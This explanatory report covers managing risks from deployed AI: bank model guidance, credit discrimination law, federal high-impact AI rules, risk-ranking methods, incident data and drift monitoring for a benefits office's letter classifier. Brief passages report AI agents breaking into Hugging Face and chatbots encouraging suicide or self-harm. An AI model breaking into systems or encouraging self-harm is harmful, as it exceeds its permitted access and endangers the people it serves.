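If the bank came to rely on the letter sorter to meet a legal deadline for answering borrowers, its purpose would become more important and it might no longer be immaterial, even if the software stayed the same. If the bank replaced it with a large language model, staff would see the same flags, but SR 26-2 would no longer cover it, because the agencies excluded generative AI as new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about how banks use generative AI. Until there is specific guidance, banks have to choose suitable controls for it under their general risk management.

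The agencies also want banks to assess their models' risk in aggregate. If a bank's models for approving loans, setting credit limits and predicting defaults all use data from the same credit bureau, one error in that data can affect all three. A bank that assessed each model separately and classed it as low-risk could miss this. The guidance does not extend this assessment to other banks' models, so the assessment would not reveal the 10,000 people whom ten lenders all wrongly reject.

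### Which law protects the bank's customers

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the surrounding discussion is about consequences for the bank. Harm to a customer counts fully only if the bank loses money or faces legal trouble as a result.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose 500 minority applicants would all repay a loan, but the bank's model wrongly rejects 30% of them, compared with 10% of other applicants who would repay. The bank then turns away 100 more of the minority applicants than it would at the lower rate. If it would have earned $200 on each loan, it loses $20,000 in earnings. No large bank would consider that loss material, even though 100 people were refused credit they should have received.

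The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main protection for these applicants. It bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, whether an employee or a model makes the decision, and it entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons they were rejected. The Fair Housing Act adds protection for home loans.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by giving a model applicants' race and letting it lower their scores. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Unequal error rates in a model that has no information about race would usually fall under disparate impact, which US regulators now pursue less actively.

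In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That July the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation it writes to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. When the OCC issued the new model guidance in April 2026, it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

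None of these steps amended the statutes, and disparate treatment remains illegal. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it has never decided whether they can under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender therefore needs to check the current regulation and the law of each state where it lends. It is still wise to measure error rates by group, even though federal examiners no longer ask for them, because state authorities may ask and a large unexplained gap can be the first sign of disparate treatment.

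### US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for the federal government's own AI systems. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's version and created a category called "high-impact AI". A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions about access to important federal benefits.

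An agency has to do the following for each high-impact system:

- test it before use;
- assess its likely effects in writing;
- monitor its performance and any harm it does;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene;
- offer affected people a remedy or an appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and were to stop using systems that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must give written reasons. Any agency that still runs a high-impact system should therefore have evidence of compliance, a waiver, or a later instruction from OMB that changes the requirements.

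If the benefits office were a federal agency, it would have the same difficulty as under the AI Act, because the flag is the main basis for deciding who waits but is not the basis for deciding a claim. The practices are at least close to what a careful office would do anyway. The count of misses, the telephone survey and the test of whether clerks defer to wrong labels would provide much of the evidence for testing, monitoring and oversight.

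M-25-21 does not bind state governments, which run much of the American benefits system. The memorandum would not have applied to Michigan's fraud detector or Idaho's formula for disability assistance, because both were state systems.

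## Ranking the risks

The law leaves most choices to the benefits office. After setting aside time to write any required documents, the staff must divide their remaining hours among the misses, the gap between groups and possible catastrophes. They could multiply each risk's likelihood by its severity, set limits that nothing may override, or screen for catastrophe first and then rank the other risks.

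### Likelihood times severity

Many organisations start with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend this kind of risk analysis to people who disagree about which dangers of AI matter. In their illustration, human extinction caused by runaway AI is low in likelihood and very high in impact, while bias and discrimination are extremely likely but lower in impact. They say that placing the risks properly would take extensive analysis and could produce a very different grid. Even a rough grid lets two managers find out whether they disagree about a risk's likelihood or its impact.

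The scores are usually judgements rather than measurements. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that assessors assign a likelihood score from the available evidence and their professional judgement, without defining a likelihood in the statistical sense. Multiplying such scores causes problems. Suppose the benefits office rates both likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. Misses happen every week and some people lose their homes as a result, so misses get 5 × 2 = 10. A catastrophe that kills a million people gets 1 × 5 = 5. The misses rank higher only because the scale treats a million deaths as two and a half times as bad as an eviction. If the severity scale ran to 20 and the misses still scored 2 on it, the catastrophe would rank higher.

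Adding more factors does not fix this. *CORTEX* (2025) is a scoring scheme for AI vulnerabilities that adjusts likelihood and impact for context, such as how exposed the public is. Two of its entries have a likelihood of 1 and impacts of 2 and 3, and their final scores are 0.512 and 0.543. The scores have three decimal places, although each input has only one digit. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft, warns that ranking by single numbers can mislead, but it keeps a modified matrix because people find matrices easy to understand.

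Multiplying the two numbers is sound when both are real quantities, such as misses per year and the share of misses that end in eviction. Even then, enough small benefits can outweigh any harm with this method.

### Limits that no benefit can buy off

A fixed limit rules out some trade-offs in advance. If an agency has decided never to score people by nationality, nobody can reopen the question by showing how much money the scores would save. The EU's ban on social scoring is one such limit. The largest AI developers' safety frameworks also use limits, in the form of capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

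Limits protect people only from the harms someone thought to list. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?* that the developers' frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold at which racial discrimination would trigger safeguards. The two exceptions are NVIDIA, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

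A badly chosen limit can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the benefits office had to switch off any classifier that missed one group's urgent letters more than twice as often as another's. Its classifier misses urgent letters from second-language writers three times as often, so the clerks would go back to opening letters in order of arrival. This would close the gap between the groups, but all 800 urgent letters from second-language writers would be late, instead of 200, and serious harms among them would rise from 20 to 80 a year.

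The rule would work better if it also included a fallback, such as paying clerks to skim every letter. Limits work well for acts that can be avoided entirely, such as scoring by nationality, but less well for error rates, because every way of sorting letters makes some errors.

### Screening before ranking

The office can instead first ask whether there is a way its system could cause a catastrophe, and then rank only the harms the system could plausibly cause. If it could cause a catastrophe, it is investigated regardless of its score. This method doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

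Screening can introduce errors. It treats a very small probability as zero, and if the staff overlook a route, later steps in the ranking won't catch the omission. Screening a hundred offices separately can miss the risk that one faulty update could affect them all at once. Suppliers also have a reason to describe their products favourably, because they want them to pass. Finally, the screen doesn't rank the systems that fail it, so a company whose toxicity model and chatbot filter both fail still has to decide which to work on first.

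For narrow systems, screening is still the best place to start, because other people can find its mistakes. A clerk can point out a step that the office missed, but nobody can show where a guess that a risk is one in 100 million went wrong.

### The break-even sum

To compare everyday errors with a catastrophe, the office needs a common unit. Suppose it counts 100 serious harms, such as evictions, as one death. This is a moral judgement, and another office could defend a different rate. The classifier's 80 serious harms a year then equal 0.8 deaths, and the catastrophe that would do as much expected harm has this probability:

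break-even probability per year = yearly harm from errors, in deaths / deaths in the catastrophe

For a catastrophe that kills 1 million people, the MIT survey's threshold, the answer is an annual probability of 8 in 10 million, or once in 1.25 million years. For one that kills 50 people, close to California's threshold, it is 1.6%, or about once in 60 years.

| Serious harms counted as one death | Harm from errors, in deaths a year | Break-even for 1 million deaths | Break-even for 50 deaths |
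|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 in 1 million | 16% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 8 in 10 million | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 8 in 100 million | 0.16% |

The office could find evidence about the smaller catastrophe. If similar systems have run for a combined n years without a disaster, the yearly probability of one is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred independent offices would need roughly two years each without a disaster to show that the probability is below 1.6%. To show that it is below 8 in 10 million, they would need 3.75 million years of combined use without one.

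Without such a record, people guess, and their guesses differ widely even about machines they know well. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) describes the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Suppose a manager at the benefits office guesses that the classifier has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing a million people. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year, so the misses matter 80 times as much as the catastrophe. If the true chance were a thousand times higher, the catastrophe would matter about 12 times as much as the misses.

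*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) usefully proposes that, in such cases, analysts should decline to give an estimate when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range for the probability that a letter classifier causes a million deaths is far wider than that. The office should therefore judge this risk by whether there is a route to the harm. Its screen found no route to a million deaths. At the lower threshold of 50, it left a partial failure as the one thing to watch.

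### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A risk does not have zero probability just because someone declines to estimate it. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be to be safely ignored. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. He adds that people managing risks often have to make decisions using imprecise and contested probabilities.

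The principle is hard to dispute, but on its own it sets no limit on how unlikely a disaster can be and still count. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of vast harm always count, anyone can force a decision by describing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for disaster from advanced AI are far from tiny. His reply is strong for future general-purpose systems, about which some of the field's leading scientists have issued warnings, but there is no comparable expert concern about letter sorting.

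Deployers can accept his principle and still decide where to spend their time, by asking what an available control would change:

expected deaths averted per year = fall in yearly probability × deaths in the catastrophe

The usual ways to reduce catastrophic risk are to restrict a system's outputs, limit its network access and guard its weights. The letter classifier has nothing dangerous to restrict or guard, so another month of such work would not lower the probability of a catastrophe and would avert no deaths, however large the imagined disaster. The useful precautions are to repeat the screen when the classifier's use changes and to monitor it for partial failures. Both take little work, and the claimants need the monitoring anyway.

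The answer is different for a chatbot's misuse filter. With 20 serious attempts a month to get help with a weapon and a 5% miss rate, the filter lets through 12 attempts a year, and halving the miss rate would stop six of them. If one missed attempt in 10 million led to a million deaths, the improvement would avert 0.6 expected deaths a year. The one-in-10-million figure is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. But the provider can test whether its miss rate has halved, and it knows which of the steps leading to those deaths the improvement affects.

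### Harm averted per hour of work

The office should also rank its everyday work by how much harm each hour averts. A large harm that nobody can reduce deserves less time than a small one that a few days' work would halve.

| Job | Hours a year | Serious harms averted | Hours per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each week's flags with the usual number | 52 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Lower the cut-off | 80 | 20 | 4 |
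| Add second-language letters to the training examples | 200 | 13 | 15 |

The figures for the cut-off come from the earlier calculation, in which catching 200 more urgent letters means 80 more hours spent on false alarms. The other two rows need further invented assumptions. The estimate for the weekly comparison assumes a one in ten chance each year of a fault that halves the number of urgent letters caught, and that the comparison would let staff notice the fault after one month instead of twelve. The estimate for the training job assumes that 200 hours of labelling would bring the miss rate for second-language writers down to everyone else's, so that 133 more of their urgent letters would be caught.

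All three rows use an assumed rate of one serious harm per ten late replies. If the true rate is one in fifty, each job takes five times as many hours per harm averted, but the order stays the same. The office can therefore rank these jobs before it telephones any claimants. It needs the survey to decide whether a job is worth doing, or to compare misses with a different kind of harm.

The ranking applies to the next block of hours, not to a whole category of work. If lowering the cut-off again would take another 160 hours and catch only 100 more urgent letters, it would take 16 hours per harm averted, so the training job should come first. The jobs also overlap, because a lower cut-off would catch some of the same letters from second-language writers. The office should recount its misses between jobs.

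### Whether unequal harm should carry extra weight

If every serious harm counts equally, the second-language job comes last in the table, but there are good reasons to object. Second-language writers already suffer more than their share of the misses, and they may have less money to fall back on after an eviction. A public authority may also do wrong by serving one group worse than another, apart from the harm of the evictions.

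Some critics think the problem starts before the harms are weighted, with the choice of which harms to count. Silva argues that the prevailing definition of AI safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Sætra and Danaher describe a similar view, in which the choice of risks to measure is political and favours some people's perspectives over others'. The table is open to this criticism, since somebody chose to count evictions and hunger, and it leaves out the humiliation of asking for help and getting no reply.

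On the other side, a tenant who loses a flat loses just as much whatever their first language, and any extra weight is arbitrary. If the telephone survey shows that evictions do more damage to second-language writers, the estimate of severity should include that, and an extra weight would count it twice.

The office can work out how much the ranking depends on this choice. The training job would come ahead of the first lowering of the cut-off only if the office gave a harm averted among second-language writers nearly four times the weight of a harm averted in general. Few managers would defend a weight of four in public. But the training job comes ahead of the second lowering without any extra weight. The office should measure severity for each group, state a modest weight such as 1.5, and see whether the order changes. Often it won't, and the staff can stop debating the weight. Discrimination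 law may require the training job in any case. A fixed limit should still rule out scoring people by nationality, because faster replies to other claimants do not compensate the person scored.

### What incident records count

A deployer with no measurements of its own might look at what has gone wrong elsewhere. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from a public database that relies on news coverage. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents.

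| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

It would be a mistake to use this table as a ranking. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count mixes three things:

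recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Their example is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. In one incident database, they found two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and several bold assumptions, they estimated that conversations with such responses in the United States rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share that went badly fell from 60% to 33% even though the total harm grew. The database alone would not have shown the scale of the harm or the fall in that share.

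News coverage is also skewed towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and away from harm that is slow or spread thinly across many people. The benefits office's 800 misses and 80 serious harms a year would probably not appear in the table, because no journalist would know that the letters had been late. The records are also a poor guide to catastrophe, because they can't include disasters that have never happened.

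Severity ratings do not solve the problem. The tracker rates severity on an ordered scale, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Giudici and colleagues therefore measure how concentrated the ratings are across severity levels, rather than treating them as quantities. Environmental harm comes first on this measure because most of its ratings are low, and malicious content comes last. These positions are reversed on a separate measure of how far the ratings for direct harm lean towards the severe end.

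The paper suggests that its concentration measure may help identify categories that need a closer look, but warns that a high value does not mean the harm is more severe or more frequent. The warning deserves more attention, because a manager who prioritized the top of the list would begin with a kind of harm that the recorded incidents seldom caused to a serious degree.

### Risks that companies never disclosed

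Companies listed in the United States must also disclose their material risks to investors, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these disclosures cover the harm AI does to other people. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 company filings, and used language models to sort both into the MIT project's 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

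In half of these incidents (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Discrimination fell in between, with filings covering fewer than half of incidents. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

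Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving systems they provided, but for only 24% of incidents involving systems they merely deployed. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. A deployer that copied its risk list from other deployers' filings would therefore probably leave out the same risks.

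The share of undisclosed incidents fell quickly, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of harms to society hardly changed, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024. People who suffer discrimination can sometimes sue or complain, which makes the harm expensive for the company, but almost nobody can sue over damage to public debate.

Like other incident research, the study uses databases that rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the US regulator. The test was also lenient, since it counted a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure. A missing disclosure does not prove that a company was unaware of the risk or broke the law, because the company may have judged the cost to investors too small to mention. The lists record losses to investors, so an office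 that wants a list of harms to claimants has to start from the claimants, for example by asking a charity that helps them appeal.

### The dispute over distraction

In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarizes their argument that talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to unlikely disasters is not available to help the people whom existing systems hurt.

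Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a careful version of this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They did not dismiss extreme risks, but thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They argued that existing systems were already doing harm that people could reduce at once, and asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with present AI. They also noted that industry leaders had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. The claim about an unforeseeable advance looks weaker since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but their point about urgency doesn't depend on it.

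Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped as volunteers to draft the statement and collect signatures, answered in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms share causes. Developers do not know how to make systems reliably do what people intend, and competition rewards companies that skip safety checks. One of their examples was the health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. They proposed shared remedies, including independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and more public money for research outside industry. They acknowledged that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

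That difference matters to anyone with a fixed budget. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), research on AI ethics concentrates on bias, fairness and the effects of AI on people and society. Catastrophic risk, technical bugs and errors on unfamiliar inputs feature only in safety research. A benefits office whose classifier failed after a change in the rules might therefore find more help in safety research than in the literature on fairness.

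In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to talk about the future, and turns legislators' attention to future systems. They found these claims largely unsupported. For instance, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have dominated policy debates in many other industries. They concede that some trade-offs exist, because cleaning biased training data might do little to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

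Some of their evidence is also out of date. They cite the California governor's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk, and his approval of bills on deepfakes, as a sign that politicians were attending to present harms. A year after the veto, the state enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. This weakens their example but does not show that SB 53 displaced any law on present harms.

Silva offers newer evidence for the critics, from 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But Silva put each paper in exactly one class and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so part of that difference follows from the definitions. Research on the reliability of narrow systems had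 its own class. The total number of papers also nearly tripled, so safety research could have overtaken ethics research without displacing it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential threats from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw items about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The items about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe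 throughout the experiments.

In one contrary result, participants in the second experiment who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones, a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

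The experiments measured public concern, not budgets. People can worry about two risks at once, but researchers have to divide their time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Settling that would require tracking money and staff over time and working out where they would have gone otherwise.

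A single deployer can settle the question from its own timesheets. If a manager at the benefits office spends 80 hours on a second catastrophe review of a classifier that has already passed the screen and has not changed, the office loses the hours it needed for a lower cut-off, which would have prevented serious harm to 20 people a year.

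## Choosing monitoring and controls

The 80 hours that a second catastrophe review would have taken could cover nearly half of a year's monitoring. The benefits office has to find the cases it misses, compare them between groups and notice when they increase. It can then choose controls by how many serious harms each one prevents.

### Finding the misses

The source that takes the least staff time is the clerks' record of which letters were urgent. Recording this for the 188,000 unflagged letters takes about 52 hours a year, at one second per letter. A colleague still has to reread a sample without seeing the flags, and an organisation without such records must rely on the sample alone.

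A simple random check of 1,000 unflagged letters would find only about four misses. From that, the office could conclude only that the yearly total was probably between 200 and 1,900, a miss rate of 3% to 21%.

Sampling by score finds more. Suppose the 18,800 unflagged letters just below the cut-off contain 600 of the misses, and the other 169,200 contain 200. If the office checks 500 letters from each band, it will find about 16 misses near the cut-off and probably one or none among the low scores. It then scales up each band separately and adds the results:

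estimated misses in a band = letters in the band × misses found / letters checked

The same 1,000 letters now yield about 17 misses instead of four, so staff have more examples to learn from. The margin of error on the total shrinks by only about a quarter, because each miss found among the low scores represents 338 misses in that band. The office still can't skip the low scores, because a check of only the letters near the cut-off would never reach the one saying "the landlord puts us outside on Friday", which scored 0.02.

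The office should also sample by group. A random check of 1,000 unflagged letters would include about 100 from second-language writers, and about one of those would be a miss. If all 1,000 letters came from second-language writers, the check would find about 11 misses.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier much like the benefits office's. It uses weighted words and phrases to score about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, and flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, gives a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024, so the model missed 20.3% of urgent messages.

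The true miss rate may be higher. The labels came from staff who flagged only messages containing particular keywords, and DWP acknowledges that other urgent messages may be labelled non-urgent in its data. A test on those labels would not count such messages as misses. To find them, someone would have to read a sample of the messages without the keywords.

### How many letters a group comparison needs

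To confirm a gap between two groups, the office needs enough urgent letters from each. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give general formulas. For miss rates and two samples of equal size, the calculation comes down to:

urgent letters per group = 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. The factor 7.85 gives the office an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's "power") and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For miss rates of 25% and 8.3%, the office needs about 75 urgent letters from each group. Only 4% of letters are urgent, so it would have to draw about 1,900 letters at random from each group to get them.

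Singh and colleagues recommend taking more cases from the group whose rate is more variable, which here means drawing 61% of the letters from second-language writers. Compared with equal samples, this saves only about 170 of some 3,700 letters. Using the clerks' records saves far more, because second-language writers send about 67 urgent letters a month, so five weeks of complete records would be enough. A smaller gap would take longer to confirm. If second-language writers' miss rate were 16.7%, the gap would be half as large, and the office would need about 240 urgent letters from each group, or three to four months of records.

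Published audits sometimes rest on fewer cases than this. One comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) uses hospital data with only 43 positive cases in one group and 31 in the other. The study also ran the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, to test how stable audit verdicts are. In one set of these tests, the limit for passing was a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included that limit, 6 changed with the settings, while none of the other 43 did. An office whose margin of error includes the limit should report that the result is unsettled and collect more letters.

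*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group may have too few cases to ever give conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap looks. Suppose the office received five urgent letters a year from people who dictate to a neighbour, and missed two. That is a miss rate of 40%, but even if the true rate were 8.3%, as it is for everyone else, two or more misses would occur by chance in about 6% of years. Staff should read the two letters and fix what they can without waiting for a significant result.

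### Noticing drift

A change in benefit rules can raise the miss rate immediately. Suppose new deadlines make some kinds of letter urgent and others ordinary. There are still 8,000 urgent letters a year, but the miss rate doubles to 20%, adding about 67 misses a month. If the office notices after one month instead of six, it prevents about 333 late replies and, at one serious harm per ten late replies, about 33 serious harms.

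Counting flags would not reveal this change, because the same words get the same scores and the classifier would still flag about 231 letters a week. Its precision would fall from 60% to 53%, which busy clerks could easily overlook.

Monitoring software offers two kinds of check. An input check compares new letters with old ones, for example by their words or scores. It needs no labels, so it can run every day. An outcome check compares the flags with what clerks later found in the letters.

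Input checks work when the letters themselves change, for example when a new benefit brings in new words, but they cannot detect a new rule that doesn't change the wording. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a data set of about 590,000 card transactions. Checks on inputs and scores detected the drift whenever the transactions changed, but never when only the link between transactions and fraud changed. In simulated data in Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), an input-only detector missed every change that affected only the rule. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while checks on its 22 inputs gave no reliable warning.

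All three studies used artificial drift, so their detection rates may not carry over to real systems. Even in real systems, though, input checks will miss any change that doesn't alter the inputs. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that these checks can also detect shifts that don't affect performance.

Some tools try to do without labels by estimating errors from the model's own scores. At the benefits office, 100 unflagged letters that each scored 0.02 would count as two expected misses. Solozobov warns that these estimates typically make a model look better than it is after a rule change. The classifier would still score the newly urgent letters at 0.02, so the estimate would stay at two.

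An outcome check can detect the new rule only once the outcomes arrive. In Oda's tests, labels that came 1,000 cases late delayed detection by exactly 1,000 cases. If the benefits office's ordinary queue is three weeks long, clerks will start recording the extra misses three weeks after the rule changes. Governments usually announce new benefit rules in advance, so staff can look for the extra misses sooner by rereading a sample of letters in the first week after each change.

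### Setting alarm limits

Clerks record about 67 misses in a normal month, and chance typically moves the count by about 8 either way. If the office sets an alarm for counts above 90, chance alone should trigger it only once in several decades. After the rule change, the expected count is 133, so the first full month of records would almost certainly trigger it.

Complete records make this possible. If the office instead reread 1,000 random unflagged letters a month, it would find about four misses in a normal month and eight or nine after the change. With a limit of ten misses, the alarm would take about three months on average to go off after the change. With a much lower limit, it would often go off by chance.

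False alarms are a practical problem because staff learn to ignore alarms. Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public data set of income records in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a method common in banking, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the past share. With 50 records a day, it gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 it averaged 1.6 false alarms, and with 300 it gave none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions, averaged fewer than one false alarm at every daily batch size.

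The benefits office receives about 770 letters per working day, enough for a daily input check on all its post. Only about 77 of these come from second-language writers, so it should run the check on that group weekly.

Stricter limits should reduce false alarms but miss more drift. Singh reports this trade-off, although the paper's detailed tables show the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter limits. The choice of method can matter more than the limit. In Oda's benchmark, two of four common error-tracking detectors gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting.

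The office also has to decide what happens after an alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that NIST, the US standards agency, held in 2025. One participant complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. Retraining does not always help much. When only the inputs had changed in Oda's simulation, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. When a rule had changed, it raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. The person who responds to the alarm should therefore read some recent letters before ordering retraining.

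The office's plan could look like this:

| Check | How often | Alarm limit | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Weekly | Fewer than 185 | 52 |
| Words in incoming letters | Weekly | A set difference from last year's letters | 26 |
| Misses that clerks record | Monthly | More than 90 | 64, including the recording |
| Rereading 1,000 unflagged letters | Twice a year | More than one urgent letter that clerks did not record | 33 |
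| Miss rates by group | Twice a year | A gap larger than chance explains | 8 |

The total is 183 hours, about a ninth of one full-time job. The weekly count of flags is there for sudden failures. If a fault halved the number of urgent letters that the classifier caught, flags would fall to about 160 a week and probably cross the limit within the first week. (A real office should base its limits on its own past weeks, because post also varies with holidays and benefit deadlines.)

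Plans like this are rare even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper recommends testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. It also warns that averages can hide a decline in one group of patients, which is why the office's plan includes miss rates by group.

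### Comparing the controls

A lower cut-off is the easiest control to try. The ranking of jobs assumed that it would add 4,800 false alarms and catch 200 more urgent letters. With a year of recorded letters, the office can replace that guess, because it can calculate what any cut-off would have flagged. Suppose the records show a better exchange, in which clerks review 7,600 more letters and the misses fall by half, from 800 to 400. This prevents 40 serious harms a year:

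7,600 extra reviews / 40 serious harms prevented = 190 reviews per serious harm

At a minute each, 190 reviews take just over three hours. If only one late reply in fifty causes serious harm, the number of reviews rises to 950, which take about 16 hours.

Clerks may resist the lower cut-off, because precision would fall from 60% to 39% and most flagged letters would be ordinary ones. It might also leave the groups as unequal as before. If misses halve in both groups, the miss rates become 12.5% for second-language writers and 4.2% for everyone else, still a threefold difference. The office would still need more second-language letters in its training examples.

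Having people review all the other letters would take much more time. Clerks would need about 3,000 hours to skim the remaining 180,400 unflagged letters on arrival, and they would prevent at most 40 additional serious harms.

A second route, such as an emergency phone line, a box to tick on a form, or a direct contact for charities, lets claimants bypass the classifier. None of these depends on the wording of a letter, so they can catch emergencies that the classifier scores very low. Suppose a phone line takes 3,000 five-minute calls a year and reaches 120 of the 400 people whose letters the classifier would still miss. Staff would spend 250 hours on calls and prevent 12 serious harms. The line needs interpreters, or it will mostly help the people whose letters the classifier already handles best.

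| Control | Hours a year | Serious harms prevented | Hours per harm | Who can still be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | 127 | 40 | 3 | People whose letters score very low |
| Emergency phone line | 250 | 12 | 21 | People who do not know about it or cannot use it |
| Clerks skim every other letter | 3,000 | Up to 40 | At least 75 | People whose letters a hurried clerk misreads |

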